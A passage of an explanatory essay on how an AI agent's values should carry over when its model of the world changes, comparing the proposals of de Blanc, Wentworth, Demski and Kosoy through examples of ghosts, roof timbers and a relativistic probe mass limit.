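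A more serious difficulty is that the search always ends with some pair of maps, even if the old states have no counterparts. Suppose a believer's old model contains a ghost that is either restless or content. The stairs creak with probability 0.8 on restless nights and 0.2 on contented ones, and she thinks an evening fire soothes the ghost. Her new model has roof timbers that are either cold or warm. The stairs creak with probability 0.8 when the timbers are cold and 0.2 when the timbers are warm, and the fire warms the timbers exactly as often as she thought it soothed the ghost.

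These two models are the same machine with different labels. De Blanc requires the method to ignore labels and to match such models state for state. "Content" therefore corresponds exactly to "warm", and by this method the believer should go on lighting fires for the sake of the wood. As in Newman's objection to structural accounts, a perfect match in structure picks out an absurd referent.

The method does better with a ghost that affects nothing. Suppose the ghost in the old model is either happy forever or sad forever, with no effect on what anyone observes. The new model has one state in place of these two. The mismatch is smallest when that state has a 0.5 probability of matching each mood. Its utility is then the same whatever the agent does, so the ghost does not affect her decisions.

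De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover an agent with new sensors or motors, such as the one that moves from the Game of Life to an office.

### A method that can return an error

Wentworth expects a general method of matching concepts to exist. In a discussion with Demski about *The Pointers Problem*, he agreed that matching fails outright for ghosts. He thought the method should return an error in such cases, whereas de Blanc's method would return a wrong answer. If natural abstractions work as he believes, these errors should be fairly rare. He granted that there is no obviously correct way to handle them.

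An error would be better than warm timbers, because a helper could stop and ask what to do. It is less clear how the method would determine when to return one. The obvious candidate is to use the guaranteed translation between natural latents and return an error for any latent that isn't natural.

This method would find a referent for ghosts and fail to find one for monogamy. The believer's latent for ghosts translates into the folklorist's latent for the local tradition, so the method would return the tradition, and a helper trying to please the believer's ghosts might spread more cheerful stories. Monogamy isn't a natural latent over the two halves of a couple's life together, so the method would return an error, even though there is usually a fact about whether a couple is monogamous.

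A better version would also check the believer's other beliefs, such as that her ghosts would still exist if everyone forgot the stories. The tradition would not, so it fails that check. But oxygen also fails to fit some of Priestley's beliefs about dephlogisticated air, so someone has to decide which beliefs count and how many failures to allow. For Papineau's undecided assumptions, it would be incorrect to output either a referent or an error.

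### Revising a concept in a way the agent would endorse

Demski doubts that translation is the right goal. There may be no good translation, and in that case he would like a helper to fail gracefully rather than settle for the best one available. He also argues that a person has no particular reason to want a translation. If an AI system came to believe that the moon was made of blue cheese, and she didn't trust that belief, she wouldn't trust the system's plans even if it had her utility function exactly right.

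His version of the ghost problem concerns the person whose morality rests on keeping her ancestors' ghosts content. If her beliefs already include how she would respond to learning that there are no ghosts, a helper that understands her well can use that response, and there is no crisis. The difficult case is one where she doesn't trust her own response and would want to think hard before acting on it. Demski describes three ways she might react:

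- She gives up the explanations that mention ghosts but keeps her values. She still thinks lying is wrong and still doesn't murder her relatives.
- She gives up every value that she had explained by ghosts. She still enjoys physical pleasure, beauty and dancing that isn't part of a ceremony, but no longer cares much about truth, life, family or diligence.
- She keeps some of those values and drops others, perhaps by asking what she would have come to value anyway and where the belief in ghosts had warped her.

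Nothing about the world's structure picks out one of these. Demski thinks she needs philosophical help, and that a helper should learn how people think such discoveries should be handled, which may differ from how they usually handle them. He proposes that AI systems pursue people's values using models that, in people's own judgement, track what they care about. For example, someone might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed a person is more than her own, even if she can't follow the psychiatrist's theory. She must believe that the psychiatrist's estimates reliably correlate with the truth, and not just with her own estimates, since the psychiatrist could achieve that by fooling her.

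Demski's proposal works well for depression but less well for ghosts. A spirit medium may, by the believer's standards, track the mood of her grandmother's ghost better than she can. A helper that follows those standards would then consult the medium, and the believer might endorse that even after long reflection. Demski accepts that standards of accuracy are subjective for latents that may not exist. So we can use his proposal to work out what she would count as a better model of the ghost, but not whether the ghost exists.

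The response she would endorse may also be hard to find. One reader of Demski's essay pointed out that a person who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to conform, or because she likes incense. If there are no ghosts, some of these motives may be values worth keeping, but you can't tell from her behaviour how much each one matters to her. Another reader thought the crisis would usually be mild, since few of a person's values depend directly on the ghosts, even if she explains them by the ghosts.

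### A loose model that every hypothesis must fit

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, objects that Wentworth's account leaves out learning. A person who learns has many hypotheses, each with a probability, rather than one fixed model, and the problem is to define a utility that makes sense under all the hypotheses.

Kosoy's earlier answer, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), was to let an agent value only differences that have observable consequences. For example, a woman in Dominica can value saving someone in Africa from malaria, even if she never sees the result, because it can be measured. Kosoy proves that for every reward of this kind, some experiment gives the correct value on average. These rewards depend only on what would follow from the agent's actions, so they are defined in every model and need no translation. Kosoy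 also doubts that de Blanc's translated utilities would always meet this condition.

The rule excludes Flying Spaghetti Monsters and ghosts whose condition makes no difference to anything the agent could observe. But it also excludes the names on the plaque if the spacecraft has gone too far for anyone ever to check them. Those names have a definite referent, so the rule excludes too much.

In a later proposal, Kosoy starts from a single, fixed "ontological model". It lists the states the agent's rewards depend on but describes only loosely how they behave. For each state and action, it allows a set of probability distributions without choosing between them. The idea comes from infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described on AXRP (2021) as a framework for cases where the world is too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe.

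Each hypothesis can have its own states, but it must include a map $\iota$ from those states to the states of the ontological model. The map has to match the two starting states. Whatever the hypothesis predicts must also, after translation, fall within what the ontological model allows. If $r$ is the reward for a state of the ontological model, the reward for a state $s$ of the hypothesis is

$$r(\iota(s))$$

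Suppose that in the believer's ontological model a ghost is either restless (worth 0) or content (worth 1), and the stairs can creak at any rate in either case. A hypothesis that contains only cooling timbers must still map each of its states to one of these two. One version could map cold timbers to "restless" and warm ones to "content", while another maps everything to "content". Both versions predict the same creaks, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If she has ruled out everything else and gives these versions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a cold night will always be worth 0.3 to her. Kosoy acknowledges that what such an agent could be guaranteed to learn is an open question.

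The result is more sensible if the ontological model treats the ghost's existence as a variable and includes a state for "no ghost". The timber hypothesis can then map everything to that state, and $r$ gives the value of a world without ghosts. But someone has to choose that value before the discovery, and Demski's believer doesn't trust herself to choose it. It is also hard to decide how strict the model should be, because a model that is too loose permits almost any map, while one that is too strict may permit no map for the true hypothesis, so the agent can't consider it.

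Kosoy agrees with Demski that a helper should use the person's hypotheses and their probabilities as well as her utility. Kosoy argues that the helper could still do better than she does because it can have different sensors and actions, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses.

### A goal about a concept that splits

The four proposals also differ over concepts that partly refer. Suppose engineers who know only Newton's physics tell an agent to keep a probe's mass at or below 100 kilograms. The probe has a rest mass of 100 kilograms and reaches 60 percent of the speed of light, at which speed its relativistic mass is 125 kilograms. The agent learns special relativity and has to decide whether the probe has exceeded the limit.

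| Proposal | What makes a concept correspond to something | Whether the probe breaks the limit | Where the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Blanc | The best overall match in behaviour | Whatever the best-fitting map implies | It finds a match even for an empty concept |
| Wentworth | A structure that a general method can find in both models | Possibly an error, since two quantities fit | It has no settled rule for when to return an error |
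| Demski | Whatever the person would endorse as tracking what she cares about | It depends on what the engineers would endorse | She may endorse a guide to something that doesn't exist |
| Kosoy | A permitted map into a fixed model | It depends on the probabilities of hypotheses with different maps | Evidence may never separate the maps |

Wentworth's and Demski's proposals fit together best. A matching method could find the two candidates, and the engineers' reasons for the limit could determine which one applies. If they set the limit to save material, the probe is within it. If they wanted to be able to stop the probe with a barrier that can absorb only so much momentum, the limit applies to relativistic mass, and the probe is 25 kilograms over.
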